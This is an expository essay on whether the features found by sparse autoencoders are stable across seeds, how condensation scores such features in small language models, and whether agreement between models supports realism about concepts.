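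Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the distinct features from several seeds to construct SAEs that were more stable and explained as much of the variance. This helps if the aim is a reproducible list of features, but a list can be reproducible because of how researchers construct it, even if there are other good ways to divide the activations.

SAEs trained on other kinds of network show similar instability. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve the differential equations of physics, and reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 between matched features from different SAE seeds. But a measure of the localisation of causal effects stayed stable across separately trained networks. Some findings made with SAEs may therefore be reproducible even when the features are not.

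A high cosine also does not guarantee that two features do the same thing. Removing a feature from an activation vector subtracts aᵢdᵢ, so the effect depends on the strength aᵢ as well as the direction dᵢ. Two features may point the same way but be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore tests whether removing either of two matched features changes the output in the same way. In DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that pass this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. It is still unclear whether the two features in a passing pair would also receive the same name in both SAEs.

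### Feature splitting

A feature in a small dictionary often corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A feature for punctuation, for example, might split into features for commas, full stops and question marks. Some researchers have also trained a second SAE on the first one's dictionary and decomposed its features into more specific ones. If each dictionary size gives a different division, we can't tell from the SAE alone which is right.

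The preference for sparsity can itself distort the features. Suppose that the activation vector for the word "lion" is the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for words that start with L and one for lions. A ReLU SAE's penalty is the sum of its feature strengths, so describing the vector with these two features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the dictionary has a spare entry that points along the sum of the two directions, that entry alone can reconstruct the vector with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. The SAE's feature for words that start with L is then inactive on "lion", a problem researchers call feature absorption.

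This happens even if training finds the best possible dictionary. The argument from intersecting planes relied on the dictionary having exactly as many entries as true features, which left no room for combinations of them. With extra entries, the sparsest description may use features that are not among the true ones.

Larger dictionaries offer more choices about which features to split and which combinations to store, and this would help explain why they agree less between seeds. However, Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause, because longer training increases absorption but also makes SAEs more alike. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the existing test was not designed for the layers they used. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides the activations but that its features can be divided further, so its dictionary is not a complete list of what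 the network uses.

### Directions that carry over between models

Features are easier to compare between models when they have labels. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used words as labels. For each word and each layer, they computed the direction in which a small change to the activations most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many texts. They then compared the angles between these directions in 23 language models from five families.

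In late layers, the tables of angles from models of different families had a CKA of 0.78, compared with 0.002 when the word labels were shuffled. The output vectors alone gave 0.64, so much of the agreement was already present in them, and following their influence back through the network increased it.

Next, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation from one model to another on some words and applied it to different ones. A rotated vector from one language model could steer another towards the chosen word, with 92% of the effect of the best unrestricted linear map. In another experiment, they subtracted the direction for "dog" from the direction for "elephant" in a language model trained only on text. They rotated the result into a model that also processes images and added it to the activations for a photograph of a dog. The second model then answered that the picture showed an elephant. Similar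 rotations worked in both directions between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text.

This is stronger evidence about individual concepts than a nearest-neighbour score, because the same word has a predictable effect in both models. Equal predictions alone would not guarantee this result, since models that make the same predictions can have different angles between their vectors.

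But the researchers chose the words. The experiment shows that the two models' "elephant" directions correspond, but not that either model represents "elephant" as a unit, or that an SAE trained without labels would find it. If we labelled "elephant or teapot" in the same way, we would expect the rotation to map the average of the two directions in one model to their average in the other, because a rotation preserves every weighted sum.

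### More than one circuit

Two researchers who agree on the parts of a network may still explain its behaviour differently. A common kind of explanation identifies a circuit, a subset of the parts that reproduces some behaviour when the rest are switched off, and then describes the algorithm the circuit carries out. Several circuits in the same network can reproduce the same behaviour in this way.

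Take the staircase lamp, which is on exactly when its two switches are in different positions. Let a and b be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down, and suppose that a small network has four neurons:

u = max(0, a − b), v = max(0, b − a), s = a + b, t = max(0, a + b − 1).

The network outputs "on" if ½(u + v) + ½(s − 2t) is greater than ¼. Both u + v and s − 2t are 1 when the switches differ and 0 when they match, so the network still gives the right answer if either pair of neurons is set to zero. A researcher who finds u and v would describe the algorithm as "the first is up and the second is down, or the reverse", while one who finds s and t would describe it as "count the switches that are up, and cancel the result if both are".

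Removing components doesn't settle which explanation is right. The answers stay correct if we switch off u and v, or if we switch off s and t instead, so each pair is sufficient and neither is necessary. We can see from the sum before the threshold that both pairs contribute to it, so the most complete explanation includes all four neurons. But in a network with millions of components, a search that stops at the first sufficient circuit would miss the other.

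The description of a single circuit can be ambiguous too. For two switches, "the positions differ" and "an odd number of switches are up" are the same rule. They would give different answers only with a third switch, which this network doesn't have.

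## What happens when a language model's features are scored by condensation?

SAEs and similar methods extract candidate concepts from a network but offer no criterion for how good a set of them is. Condensation can supply one because it defines a good organisation of concepts, though it gives no procedure for finding one. In April 2026, Kirchner combined the two by calculating the conditioned score of features from small language models, which apparently nobody had done before. Kirchner reported this informal first attempt in a single-author blog post and relied on a language model for most of the code.

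### From activations to a score

Kirchner's main experiments use 50,000 short windows of text, with the word at each position as a given variable. A language model reads each window, and the pipeline records its activations at the last word, because only then has the model processed the whole window. Three methods then extract a few hundred features each: an SAE; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most; and, as a control, a random choice of directions.

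Kirchner converts each feature's numerical strength to on or off, counting the feature as on in, say, the 15% of windows where it is strongest. He tried a range of percentages and reported the best score for each method. Each feature's scope is the set of positions whose words share mutual information with it. The most informative features become latent variables, and every word also has its own variable, so no information about the text is lost.

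The final step compares this model's conditioned score with the score for storing each word separately. Suppose that the features, F, all have the same scope. On the query for all the words, including them changes the score by

H(F) − Σ I(Xᵢ;F),

where the sum runs over the words Xᵢ in the scope. We have to read the features, which takes H(F) bits, but each word then needs fewer bits because the features already provide some of its information. In the example of three words and a topic, the topic takes 1 bit to read and saves 1 bit on each word, so the score falls by 2 bits.

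A feature that gives information about only one word can never improve the score, because reading it takes at least as many bits as it saves. To improve the score, a feature about two words has to share, on average, more than half of its entropy with each of them. The score therefore favours features that can be inferred from many words, and natural latents also require this redundancy.

Using separate storage as the baseline avoids estimating the entropy of the text itself, which would be difficult with 50,000 samples. But it means we can't tell from the results on real text how close the features come to a perfect condensation.

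### Which words is a feature about?

An SAE produces directions without scopes, so a researcher has to choose a rule for assigning scopes. Kirchner trained a four-layer network on the three-word data and found that a linear probe could recover the topic from its activations every time. The network had therefore learned the topic, but the probe's success does not determine the topic's scope.

One simple rule is to include in a feature's scope every word the network has read so far, since the activations depend on all of them. But then all the features at the same position have the same scope. Another rule, attribution, is to remove a feature from the activations and check which predictions get worse. Without the topic, the network is worse at predicting the second and third words. Its prediction of the first word doesn't change, because it makes that one before it has any evidence about the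 topic. Attribution therefore gives the topic the scope {2, 3}, as in one of the badly organised models of the earlier example.

Mutual information gives the scope {1, 2, 3}, because each word reveals the topic. Kirchner points out that attribution identifies the predictions a feature affects, whereas mutual information identifies the words it is about. Condensation concerns the organisation of the data, so mutual information suits it better. But a feature can share information with a word without affecting the network's output, so explaining the network's behaviour still requires attribution.

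Mutual information with one word at a time can also give the wrong scope. In the example of 36 points, a cluster's position on the page is informative about the other cluster in its group, because the two lie close together. The rule would therefore include the points of both clusters in the scope of that position, and a query about the other cluster would read 4 irrelevant bits. Conditioning the mutual information on the variables of wider scope would avoid this, but we would need to know those variables already.

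The rule can also make a scope too narrow. In the staircase lamp example, the first switch by itself shares no information with the lamp, although the two switches together determine whether the lamp is on. The rule would give the first switch a scope containing only itself.

Kirchner mentions that one could instead train the SAE on texts cut off at every possible length and check where each feature appears, though this would take more compute.

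### Planted concepts and children's stories

The first test with all three methods used artificial data with known concepts. Each sample had eight positions and seven yes-or-no concepts: one about all eight positions, two about four each, and four about adjacent pairs. Each concept was present 15% of the time. Besides adding noise, Kirchner packed the seven concepts into six dimensions, so that the SAE had to separate overlapping signals.

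The SAE's score was 86% of the way from that of separate storage to that of the true concepts with their true scopes. It scored best when its features were on 15% of the time, which was the concepts' true rate, although the scoring used no information about that rate. PCA and the random directions did much worse. The pipeline can therefore recover known concepts, but the data closely match the assumptions behind SAEs, since a few rare concepts combine to produce each sample. All the concepts also had the same rate, so a single percentage could suit every feature, which is unlikely for real text.

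The SAE could have scored 86% without finding all seven concepts. A concept with a rate of 15% has an entropy of 0.61 bits. If every position revealed its concepts exactly, the widest concept would save this amount seven times, the two middle ones three times each, and the four narrow ones once each, for a total of 17 savings. A method that missed two of the narrow concepts entirely would still achieve 15 of the 17, or 88%.

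The next test ran two networks, a small four-layer one and the smallest GPT-2, on eight-word openings from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For both networks, the SAE scored best, PCA second and the random directions last, but the differences were smaller than on the artificial data. The SAE's top feature was on for stories that begin "once upon a time there was a", so it was informative about every position. PCA's top feature recorded whether the last word was a function word, such as "a" or "to", so it was informative about only that position.

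Kirchner also tested whether the features were interpretable by giving a language model 12 examples of each one. The model wrote a one-line description of the feature and used it to predict when the feature would be on in new examples. Average accuracy for the top eight features was 0.62 for the SAE, 0.55 for PCA and about 0.52 for the random directions; guessing would give 0.50. But the "once upon a time" feature scored 0.95, so the other seven SAE features must have averaged about 0.57, only slightly above PCA's average.

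### Three controls

The controls used data on which no method should save any bits. The first set was sentences made from a template, with each gap filled independently. The second was two-digit additions, which GPT-2 can't do, so its activations don't contain the carried digit. The third was random 12-token windows from web pages. On all three, every method scored within about 0.1 bits of separate storage.

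These controls are useful because estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be too high. With 50,000 windows and 5,000 equally common words, a feature unrelated to the text would appear to share about 0.07 bits with the word at each position. Over 12 positions, this adds up to almost 0.9 bits, enough to make a meaningless feature look useful. The controls suggest that this error did not produce the savings in the other tests.

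The result for web pages is the hardest to interpret, since real text contains shared concepts. Kirchner attributes it to the choice of given variables. The third word often plays the same role in the opening of each story, but the third word of a random window of text could be anything. Kirchner suggests using grammatical units such as noun phrases as the given variables instead.

That explanation seems incomplete, because a topic affects the words of a window wherever the window starts. Window length may matter more. A feature that is on 15% of the time takes 0.61 bits to read, so in a window of 12 tokens it must provide more than 0.05 bits per token to save anything. Knowing that a text is about law probably tells us less than that about a typical word, since so many words are "the" or "of". In a window of 100 tokens, about 0.006 bits per token would be enough.

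### Why did PCA do better on repeated words?

In the remaining test, GPT-2 read five random words from a pool of 50, followed by a repeat of the first word. The correct continuation is the second word, which GPT-2 predicted 75% of the time. The first and sixth positions always contain the same word, so the ideal model has one latent variable for that word, with scope {1, 6}.

PCA scored clearly better than the SAE, although Kirchner had expected the opposite. Each method could keep four on/off features. The SAE's features each detected a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", and were each on for about 2% of the inputs. PCA's features were each on for about 20% of the inputs and divided the pool more coarsely. The table shows how many bits of information about the repeated word four such features can provide.

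| What the model stores | Pool of 50 words | Pool of 8 words |
|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 5.64 | 3 |
| Four one-word detectors | 0.56 | 2 |
| Four on/off features, each on for 20% of inputs | at most 2.9 | at most 2.9 |

With 50 words, all four detectors are off 92% of the time, and we then know only that the word is one of the other 46. A feature that is on for 20% of inputs has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so four such features can provide up to 2.9 bits if they are independent and depend only on the word. The first and sixth words both reveal these features, so the saving on the query for everything equals the information in the table. The calculation also predicts a smaller advantage for PCA with a pool of eight words, which is what Kirchner found.

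The result depends on the limit of four features. Forty-nine detectors would determine the word, since if all were off, the word would have to be the fiftieth. Kirchner concedes that an SAE allowed 50 features might win, but prefers to see the result as feature splitting, in which the SAE breaks up one concept into 50 features. Both descriptions are correct. The test shows that on/off detectors are an inefficient way to store a choice between many options when only a few detectors are allowed, but it doesn't show that the SAE failed to capture the information.

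It also shows little about how GPT-2 completes the pattern. The activations come from the sixth position, where the network has just read the repeated word, and any language model's activations there would encode the current word. So a network that could not continue the pattern might have the same detectors.

Kirchner also uses this test to answer the objection that the score is circular because the scopes depend on mutual information and the score rewards features that share information with many words. Kirchner replies that the SAE's features had at least as much mutual information as PCA's but still scored worse. This is hard to reconcile with the numbers above, since a feature that is on for 2% of inputs can't share more than 0.14 bits with any word. The claim may be true of the features' strengths before Kirchner converted them to on or off. Either way, the score depends directly on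 mutual information, as the formula shows. This is appropriate for measuring redundancy, but it means a good score isn't independent evidence that the features are redundant.

### Split features and other predictions

Kirchner predicts that when an SAE splits a concept into several features, those features will have the same scope, and that merging them will improve the score. If so, researchers could detect splitting by looking for groups of features with the same scope. They could also choose a method to suit each part of a network, using SAEs for yes-or-no properties (such as whether a text is Python code) and another method for choices between many options.

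Whether merging improves the score depends on how we count. Eisenstat's definition allows only one latent variable per scope, so 50 detectors with the scope {1, 6} count as a single variable with 50 components. That variable has an entropy of 5.64 bits, the same as the word, so merging the detectors would not change the score. If we instead add up the detectors' entropies, the total is 50 × 0.14, or about 7.1 bits, and merging lowers it by about 1.4 bits. The prediction therefore requires a score that penalizes each feature separately, or a limit on the number of features. Such a penalty seems reasonable, but the theory does not include one.

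A shared scope is also only weak evidence of splitting, because a text's cheerfulness and formality may both affect every word without being parts of one concept.

Converting features to on or off is probably the pipeline's most serious limitation, because it discards most of the information in a feature's strength and can add noise. If the threshold made a one-word detector count as on for 20% of inputs, with the extra cases occurring at random, the detector would take 0.72 bits to read but save less than 0.1 bits. Kirchner had to try many thresholds before comparisons between methods became stable. Dividing a feature's strength more finely would preserve more information but make the entropies harder to estimate.

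Kirchner counts about a dozen such choices in the pipeline. The methods ranked in the same order under every change Kirchner tried, but the size of the differences depended partly on how much weight each query received. Longer texts would also be difficult, because the number of possible scopes doubles with each additional word, from 255 for eight words to about 10¹⁵ for 50. Considering only scopes that match a phrase or clause would make the number manageable, but it would also build a linguist's concepts into a test meant to find which concepts the data require.

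### Testing whether two condensations agree

None of these experiments tests the objectivity theorem, as Kirchner acknowledges. They compare the scores of different feature sets, while the theorem concerns whether two sets with good scores determine each other. Kirchner suggests training two SAEs with different seeds, extracting their top features and checking whether they agree in the way the theorem requires. There appears to be no published run of this test. *Research directions in condensation*, which cites Kirchner's post, calls for less artificial examples but reports no experiment.

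The test would have to measure more than the similarity of directions. Suppose one SAE has detectors for 49 of the 50 words, while the other has coarser features that together identify the word. The detectors would have no close matches among the coarser features, but each set would determine the other completely. The test would therefore need to measure the conditional entropy of one SAE's features at or above a scope, given the other's. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features lie in reproducible subspaces, which gives some reason to expect such agreement even where individual features differ.

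Keeping only the top few features could make the test fail without counting against the theorem. If one SAE's top four detectors are for "gym", "pen", "fan" and "cup" and the other's are for four different words, each set has 0.56 bits of entropy and leaves about 0.55 bits of the other unknown. But the theorem does not predict that these sets agree, because neither is a good condensation. Each leaves out about 5 bits of the information that the first and sixth words share.

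A good test therefore has to establish that both models score well in absolute terms. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) shows what to measure. It divides the excess of the conditioned score over the entropy of the answer into two non-negative parts. One is the uncertainty that remains, after we see the answer, about the latent variables we read. The other is the dependence among those latent variables that the ones of wider scope do not explain. If the excess is small enough on the relevant queries, both parts are small, and the conditions behind the agreement theorem hold, except for the limit on the number of latent variables. The converse requires a stronger assumption, because a model can meet the conditions for agreement and still score badly on small queries, as with the sums of dice. Researchers should report the two parts as well as the total.

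The artificial data would be a sensible place to start, because we know the true concepts and can calculate the entropy. But even there the SAE may not score well enough. If every position revealed its concepts exactly, the largest possible saving would be 17 × 0.61, or 10.4 bits, and the SAE's 14% shortfall would be about 1.5 bits. That is more than twice the entropy of any single concept, so a bound based on this total could not guarantee that two such SAEs agree about any of them. Calculating the bound from each concept's error might make it tighter.

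The test also needs controls. Two models that store every word separately agree perfectly, so agreement is interesting only for features that span several words and save bits. Two SAEs might also agree because they share an architecture and a bias toward rare on/off features. Comparing an SAE with a different method that scores equally well would be more convincing. The theorem would gain some practical support if, across many pairs of feature sets, the sets in better-scoring pairs also determined each other more completely.

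### Training networks to condense

Kirchner also suggests training features to minimise the score directly, so that training would learn both the features and the thresholds at which they turn on. A small change in a feature usually leaves its on/off values unchanged, so ordinary gradient-based training would need a smooth approximation. Learning the scope would pose a similar problem, because a word is either in it or not.

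One of two other uses Demski proposes in *Condensation* is to treat a network's activations as the given variables and condense them into more interpretable features. A scope would then be a set of neurons, whereas in Kirchner's experiments it is a set of words. This difference matters for claims about uniqueness, because the objectivity theorem could apply to two condensations of the same network's activations, but not directly to condensations of two separately trained networks, whose neurons are different given variables. With words as the given variables, one can compare features from any two networks that read the same text.

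Demski also proposes designing new networks that resemble condensation, in the hope that they will be easier to interpret. A commenter extends this idea to the external memories that some AI systems use, which already store documents with tags or summaries. Organising such a memory by condensation might reduce how much the system retrieves and make it easier to see why it retrieved a particular document.

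A commenter on Gillen's algorithmic version of the theory compares it to parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components. Filan (2025), in *41*, discusses one version of parameter decomposition with Lee Sharkey, the interpretability researcher who proposed it as a way to detect the mechanisms by which a network computes. In the comparison, the network corresponds to the program that prints the data, the components to the latent strings, and a component's causal importance to a string's scope. The components combine by addition, so a researcher can run the network with only some of them, much as the program can run with only some of its strings.

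The commenter notes that in condensation, a latent variable's scope stays the same when its value changes, whereas retraining a component can change where it matters. The difference Kirchner found between attribution and mutual information also applies here. Causal importance measures a component's effect on the network's output, so it need not match the part of the data that the component is about.

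## Does agreement between models show that concepts are "out there"?

Realists about concepts hold that some ways of dividing up the world are correct whether or not anybody uses them. Agreement between models seems to support this view, and the theorems seem to make the support rigorous. The argument runs as follows:

1. Two agents model the same given variables and assign them the same probabilities.
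2. Each agent organises the given variables well.
3. A theorem then implies that the agents' concepts determine each other.
4. The agents may differ in every other way, so these concepts depend on the data and not on the agent.
5. The data come from the world, so the concepts belong to the world.

Wentworth makes a related argument from the success of science. He suggests that science could hardly work as it does unless small summaries of one part of the world often contained what is relevant to distant parts. But he claims that we can pick the parts so that the summaries are small. Other agents might pick different parts, and the argument above assumes that they don't.

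### The same three bits, divided differently

Suppose three fair coins decide whether a toy is round or long (T), red or blue (a), and hard or soft (b). A camera records the toy's shape and colour, X₁ = (T, a). A person feeling the toy in the dark records its shape and hardness, X₂ = (T, b). Shape is an exact natural latent because we can read it from either record and, once we know it, knowing the colour doesn't help us predict the hardness. A perfect condensation stores the shape with scope {1, 2}, the colour with scope {1}, and the hardness with scope {2}. Any agent that organises these two records well must have a concept of shape.

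If a probe that measures only hardness replaces the hand, the given variables become (T, a) and b. The two records still determine everything about the toy, but they are now independent. The only natural latent is a constant, and a perfect condensation stores shape and colour together in one variable. The toys haven't changed and still have 3 bits of entropy, but nothing in the data now singles out shape as a concept.

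Dividing the same information differently gives different concepts. Let p be 1 if an odd number of the bits T, a and b are 1, and 0 otherwise. Then p, a and b are also three independent fair bits, and together they determine T.

| First record | Second record | Information in common | Shared concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, a | T, b | 1 bit | Shape |
| a, T | a, b | 1 bit | Colour |
| p, a | p, b | 1 bit | p |
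| T, a | b | 0 bits | None |
| T, a, b | T, a, b | 3 bits | The whole toy |

Every row has a perfect condensation, so the theorem guarantees agreement among all agents who start from the same row. Agents who start from different rows may find entirely different shared concepts, because T, a and p are independent of one another. The concepts agents agree on therefore depend on how the data are divided into records, but they aren't a matter of taste, since an agent with a camera and a hand cannot decide that its two records share colour.

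### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) explains why dismissing p as artificial is harder to justify than it looks. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about emeralds not examined before t.

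One could object that the definition of "grue" mentions a time, while "green" doesn't need one. Goodman replies that this depends on which words we start with. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green things as those that are grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. In the toys, likewise, T is 1 exactly when an odd number of p, a and b are 1, and the same holds with T and p swapped, so each looks contrived to somebody who starts with the other.

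Part of Goodman's puzzle doesn't affect the theorems. Suppose ten stones from one mine are all the same colour, either green or blue, and five of them are first observed after time t. We can record each stone as green or blue, or as grue or bleen. Either way, we can work out the colour of all ten from any one record, so the natural latent is the same except for the names of its values.

The rest of the puzzle concerns the argument's first assumption, that the agents make the same predictions. A person who expects all the stones to be grue expects the last five to be blue if the first five are green. This person assigns different probabilities to the ten stones than someone who expects them all to be green, so the theorems don't apply, and no observation before t will show which of the two is wrong. The assumption therefore presupposes that the agents have already chosen between green and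 grue. Goodman thought we should prefer the terms that people have long used in successful predictions. That makes the right concepts depend partly on the history of our language, so it gives realism little support.

### Do the senses and physics fix the division?

A better reply is that agents don't choose their given variables from all the mathematical possibilities. Cameras and hands exist, but a sensor for p would have to detect shape, colour and hardness separately and then combine the results.

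In *Natural abstractions are observer dependent*, a published conversation with Wentworth, Martín Soto argues against him that pressure is a useful concept only to those who care about the large-scale behaviour of a gas. Nobody can work out from the pressure where one particular molecule is, so somebody interested only in that molecule would need another concept. Wentworth answers that "you don't get to pick which macrostates to track", because our observations determine what we can distinguish. Collisions soon wipe out the effect of any detail too fine for us to measure. Pressure, volume and temperature then summarise everything we can use to predict even the single molecule's behaviour.

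A rough calculation supports Wentworth. A molecule in the air around us collides about 7 billion times a second, and each collision multiplies an error in its predicted direction by roughly 200. An observer who knew the direction to 20 decimal places would lose track of the molecule after about nine collisions, or a little over a nanosecond. Knowing it to 40 decimal places would add only about one more nanosecond. Pressure is still a concept for observers of limited precision, but any observer we are likely to meet has limited precision.

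Soto accepts this and concludes that if observations determine which summaries are useful, observers with different senses may have different natural abstractions. Wentworth agrees but expects the differences to shrink. People can't see infrared light, but they can build thermal cameras. An agent that doesn't know what information it will need has a reason to build such instruments, and the more it builds, the less its original senses matter. Soto finds this reasonable but would like a quantitative argument for it.

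One commenter on the conversation discusses the whitebark pine, which grows as a sprawling shrub on exposed mountainsides and as an upright tree in milder places. Somebody who recorded only the shapes of plants would sort them into shrubs and trees and wouldn't need the concept of the species. Somebody who recorded more features would need it to explain what the shrubs and some of the trees have in common. The example supports both sides, because the first observer's concepts didn't reliably predict which ones others would use, but wider observation corrected them.

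Physics also constrains the division more directly. Forces weaken with distance and influences take time to travel, so what happens in one place depends mostly on what is nearby. A division into places and times reflects this, but a division into p, a and b generally doesn't. *Natural Latents* describes systems in which, after a while, one part of the state is almost certainly unchanged and the rest is thoroughly scrambled. The unchanged part, such as the energy of an isolated gas, is then approximately a natural latent between the earlier state and the later one. This only requires dividing the system into its earlier and later states, which is hardly an arbitrary choice.

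Location doesn't settle how large the parts should be, which matters because, as we saw, single coin flips have no natural latent while large batches have an approximate one. Location also helps less with concepts like "dog", because we have to know which things are dogs before we can work out what they all have in common. One remedy is to sort things by their measured properties and check that different choices of properties give the same groups. A commenter on an introductory *Natural Latents* post objects that this only moves the choice from objects to properties, because we pick the properties from those we already consider relevant. That seems right, but the check can still rule out some groups. A group such as "things weighing between 9 and 10 kilograms" would break up if we sorted by anything other than weight, while dogs mostly stay together.

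### Organising data well

The argument also assumes that both agents organise the data well. An agent with unlimited memory and time could keep the raw data and do without concepts. A sceptic might conclude that concepts are conveniences for limited agents rather than part of the world.

The need for a summary comes from the agent, but the data determine which summary is best, just as only travellers care about the shortest route over a mountain range, but the mountains determine which route it is. A more serious restriction is that many data sets have no perfect condensation. Even where the theorem applies, it gives no reason to prefer "plural" to the variable that means plural for animals and singular for tools. An argument from agreement can therefore support realism about some concepts at most.

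### From the data to the world

Even if everyone who models a certain data set must share a concept, that concept may correspond to nothing behind the data. For example, two language models trained on different halves of a library of fantasy novels would both need something like a variable for whether a passage involves a dragon, because it helps predict so many words, from "scales" to "hoard". Their agreement would be excellent evidence of a pattern in the novels but no evidence that dragons exist.

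In *Condensation*, Demski imagines studying a machine from the outside, without taking it apart. A perfect condensation of the machine's behaviour posits only the hidden states needed to explain that behaviour. This is economical, but the resulting concepts describe what the machine does and may reveal little about how it is built. Condensation would assign the same latent variables to a quartz clock and a clockwork one that made the same errors.

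Quine raised a similar doubt about language in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever one of these is present, so are the others. If the given variables record only what is present on each occasion, the three meanings are a single latent variable, and no theorem about entropies can separate them.

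Hilary Putnam goes further in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He reinterprets the words "cat" and "mat" so that "a cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same possible situations as before, although "cat" now refers to cherries in some of them, including the actual one. *Natural Latents* cites Quine for a different problem, that models with the same predictions can have different internal structures. The theorems limit how much those structures can differ. They can show that Alice's variable and Bob's always carry the same information, but they don't determine what either variable refers to.

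A realist can make the more modest claim that our theories capture how things in the world are related, not what those things are. John Worrall defended this view, called structural realism, in a 1989 paper. It explains why some equations survive when scientists abandon the theory they came from.

The strength of the Sun's gravity, for example, is approximately a natural latent. We can calculate it from the size and period of either Earth's orbit or Mars's, and once we know it, one orbit gives us almost no further information about the other. Newton attributed it to a force and Einstein to the curvature of spacetime, but astronomers kept using the variable. Wentworth and Lorell hope to give scientists a guarantee that such variables will survive a change of theory, by applying their theorem to an old theory and its successor in place of Alice and Bob. The guarantee covers the variable's values,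 but beliefs about what gravity is can still change completely.

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's early version of structuralism. He argued that saying only that the world has a certain structure tells us little more than how many things it contains, because we can arrange any large enough collection to have that structure. The toys have the same problem on a small scale. If we allow every division of the three bits, the data have all the structures in the table at once. A claim about the world's structure is informative only if something restricts the divisions, and physical location is the best candidate so far.

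### How much do the theorists claim?

Wentworth makes the boldest claim. In *The Plan*, a 2025 update on his research, he calls part of his approach "territory-first" because it starts with properties of physical systems rather than minds. He says a few quantities, such as a gas's energy, volume and number of particles, summarise everything anyone can use to predict its motion more than a short time ahead. He considers this a fact about the gas that holds whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

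The calculation about molecules suggests that he is nearly right about gases, but what an observer can use also depends on what the observer can do. Erwin Hahn's spin echo experiments of 1950 illustrate this. A radio pulse sets the nuclei in a sample rotating in step. They gradually drift out of step, and their signal fades. A second pulse reverses the drift, and the signal returns. Just before the second pulse, the sample's total magnetisation is zero, the same as in a sample whose nuclei are thoroughly disordered and would produce no echo. The total is therefore a good enough summary for an observer who can only watch, but not for one who can send the second pulse.

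The toy examples fit Eisenstat's more cautious, intersubjective aim. All agents with a camera and a hand must have the concept of shape, but nothing makes their pair of records the correct one. The examples also support Demski's remark that the mathematics is more objective than that aim, because the choice of records determines which concept the agents share.

Daniel Dennett's paper *Real Patterns* (1991) takes a position between the two. For Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has found it. His main example is the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, move one cell diagonally every four steps. The rules refer only to cells, but anyone who recognises a glider can predict where it will be in 400 steps without working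 out the steps between.

Dennett also allows that two people can see different real patterns in the same data. Their descriptions leave different details unexplained, but both predict well, and no further fact makes one of them correct. Under condensation, two people who both organise the data perfectly must agree. Dennett's kind of disagreement therefore requires that at least one of them settles for a worse organisation, or that no perfect one exists, as is probably the case for most real data.

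A commenter on Soto's conversation borrows another of Dennett's examples, the point in America that has half the population on each side, which is well defined but useless. The commenter suggests that pressure is different because it influences so many other things. Soto replies that we have to say which other things, since for any quantity we can define just as many others that it affects. This is Newman's objection again, and the answer must again be that some quantities matter because physical processes or our instruments respond to them, and that mathematics alone doesn't pick them out.

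Richard Boyd argues in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Requiring such a mechanism would help here. No single property is essential to such a kind, so a tiger with three legs is still a tiger. Boyd also holds that a kind is natural relative to a particular discipline, so chemists and ecologists may rightly sort the same things differently.

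Boyd's clusters resemble natural latents, but the theorems don't involve mechanisms. Another comment on Soto's conversation shows what a mechanism adds. Long before anyone could read DNA, biologists could tell that something must carry the information that makes trees of one species so similar. They knew there was a natural latent without knowing its value. Biochemists later found the molecule, which gave them a way to check the concept without relying on how trees look. The "dragon" cluster also has a mechanism, but it is writers reading each other's books.

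### A common world or a common training set?

Separately trained networks may agree because they are converging on how people see and describe the world, rather than on a reality independent of people. Image models learn from photographs that people chose to take, and language models learn from text that people chose to write. Both kinds of data are full of cars, dogs and meals because people notice these things. Data sets with different names are often samples of the same internet. The networks also have similar architectures and training methods, which favour similar solutions.

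More varied data would help but might not remove the problem, because people also designed satellites and medical scanners and chose what to point them at. Physics gives another reason for doubt, since the best concepts at one scale don't always combine neatly with those at another. Ray theory explains shadows and mirrors very well, but it predicts infinite brightness along the bright lines that sunlight makes on the floor of a swimming pool. Explaining the fine detail of those lines requires a theory of waves. A network that learned from all scales at once might end up with a patchwork of concepts, as physicists have.

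The main reply is that human data depend on the world as well as on humans. People decide to photograph cars, but the cars determine most of what the photographs look like. Choosing what to record can leave things out or make rare things seem common, but it can't easily produce a detailed regularity that isn't in the world. This argument is convincing for photographs but weaker for text, because writers can describe things that don't exist, such as dragons.

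Networks can also learn things that the people who gathered the data didn't put into it. Rives, Meier and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 250 million protein sequences alone. Using linear functions of its activations, they could predict which parts of a protein touch when it folds. Evolution produced the sequences, and researchers can check the folded shapes separately with X-rays. The result shows that learning to predict data can reveal facts about what produced the data, though it isn't evidence that different networks agree.

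To separate the two explanations, we need cases where they predict different results. Suppose that under both, image and language models trained on human data have a 90% chance of agreeing about dogs. Finding that they agree then doesn't change the odds between the explanations. Now suppose that one network learns from human photographs and another from the sonar echoes of a drone that flies random routes. If agreement has a 70% chance under the common-world explanation and a 20% chance under the shared-data explanation, observing it would multiply the odds in favour of a common world by 3.5, while disagreement would multiply them by 0.3/0.8, or about 0.4. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why another comparison of photographs with their captions would add so little evidence.

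Simulations would allow a cleaner test because researchers can change the simulated world separately from how it is recorded. They could program a simulated reporter with rules for which events to describe and which words to use.

| | Same reporter | Independent reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Same world | Both explanations predict agreement | Only a common world predicts agreement |
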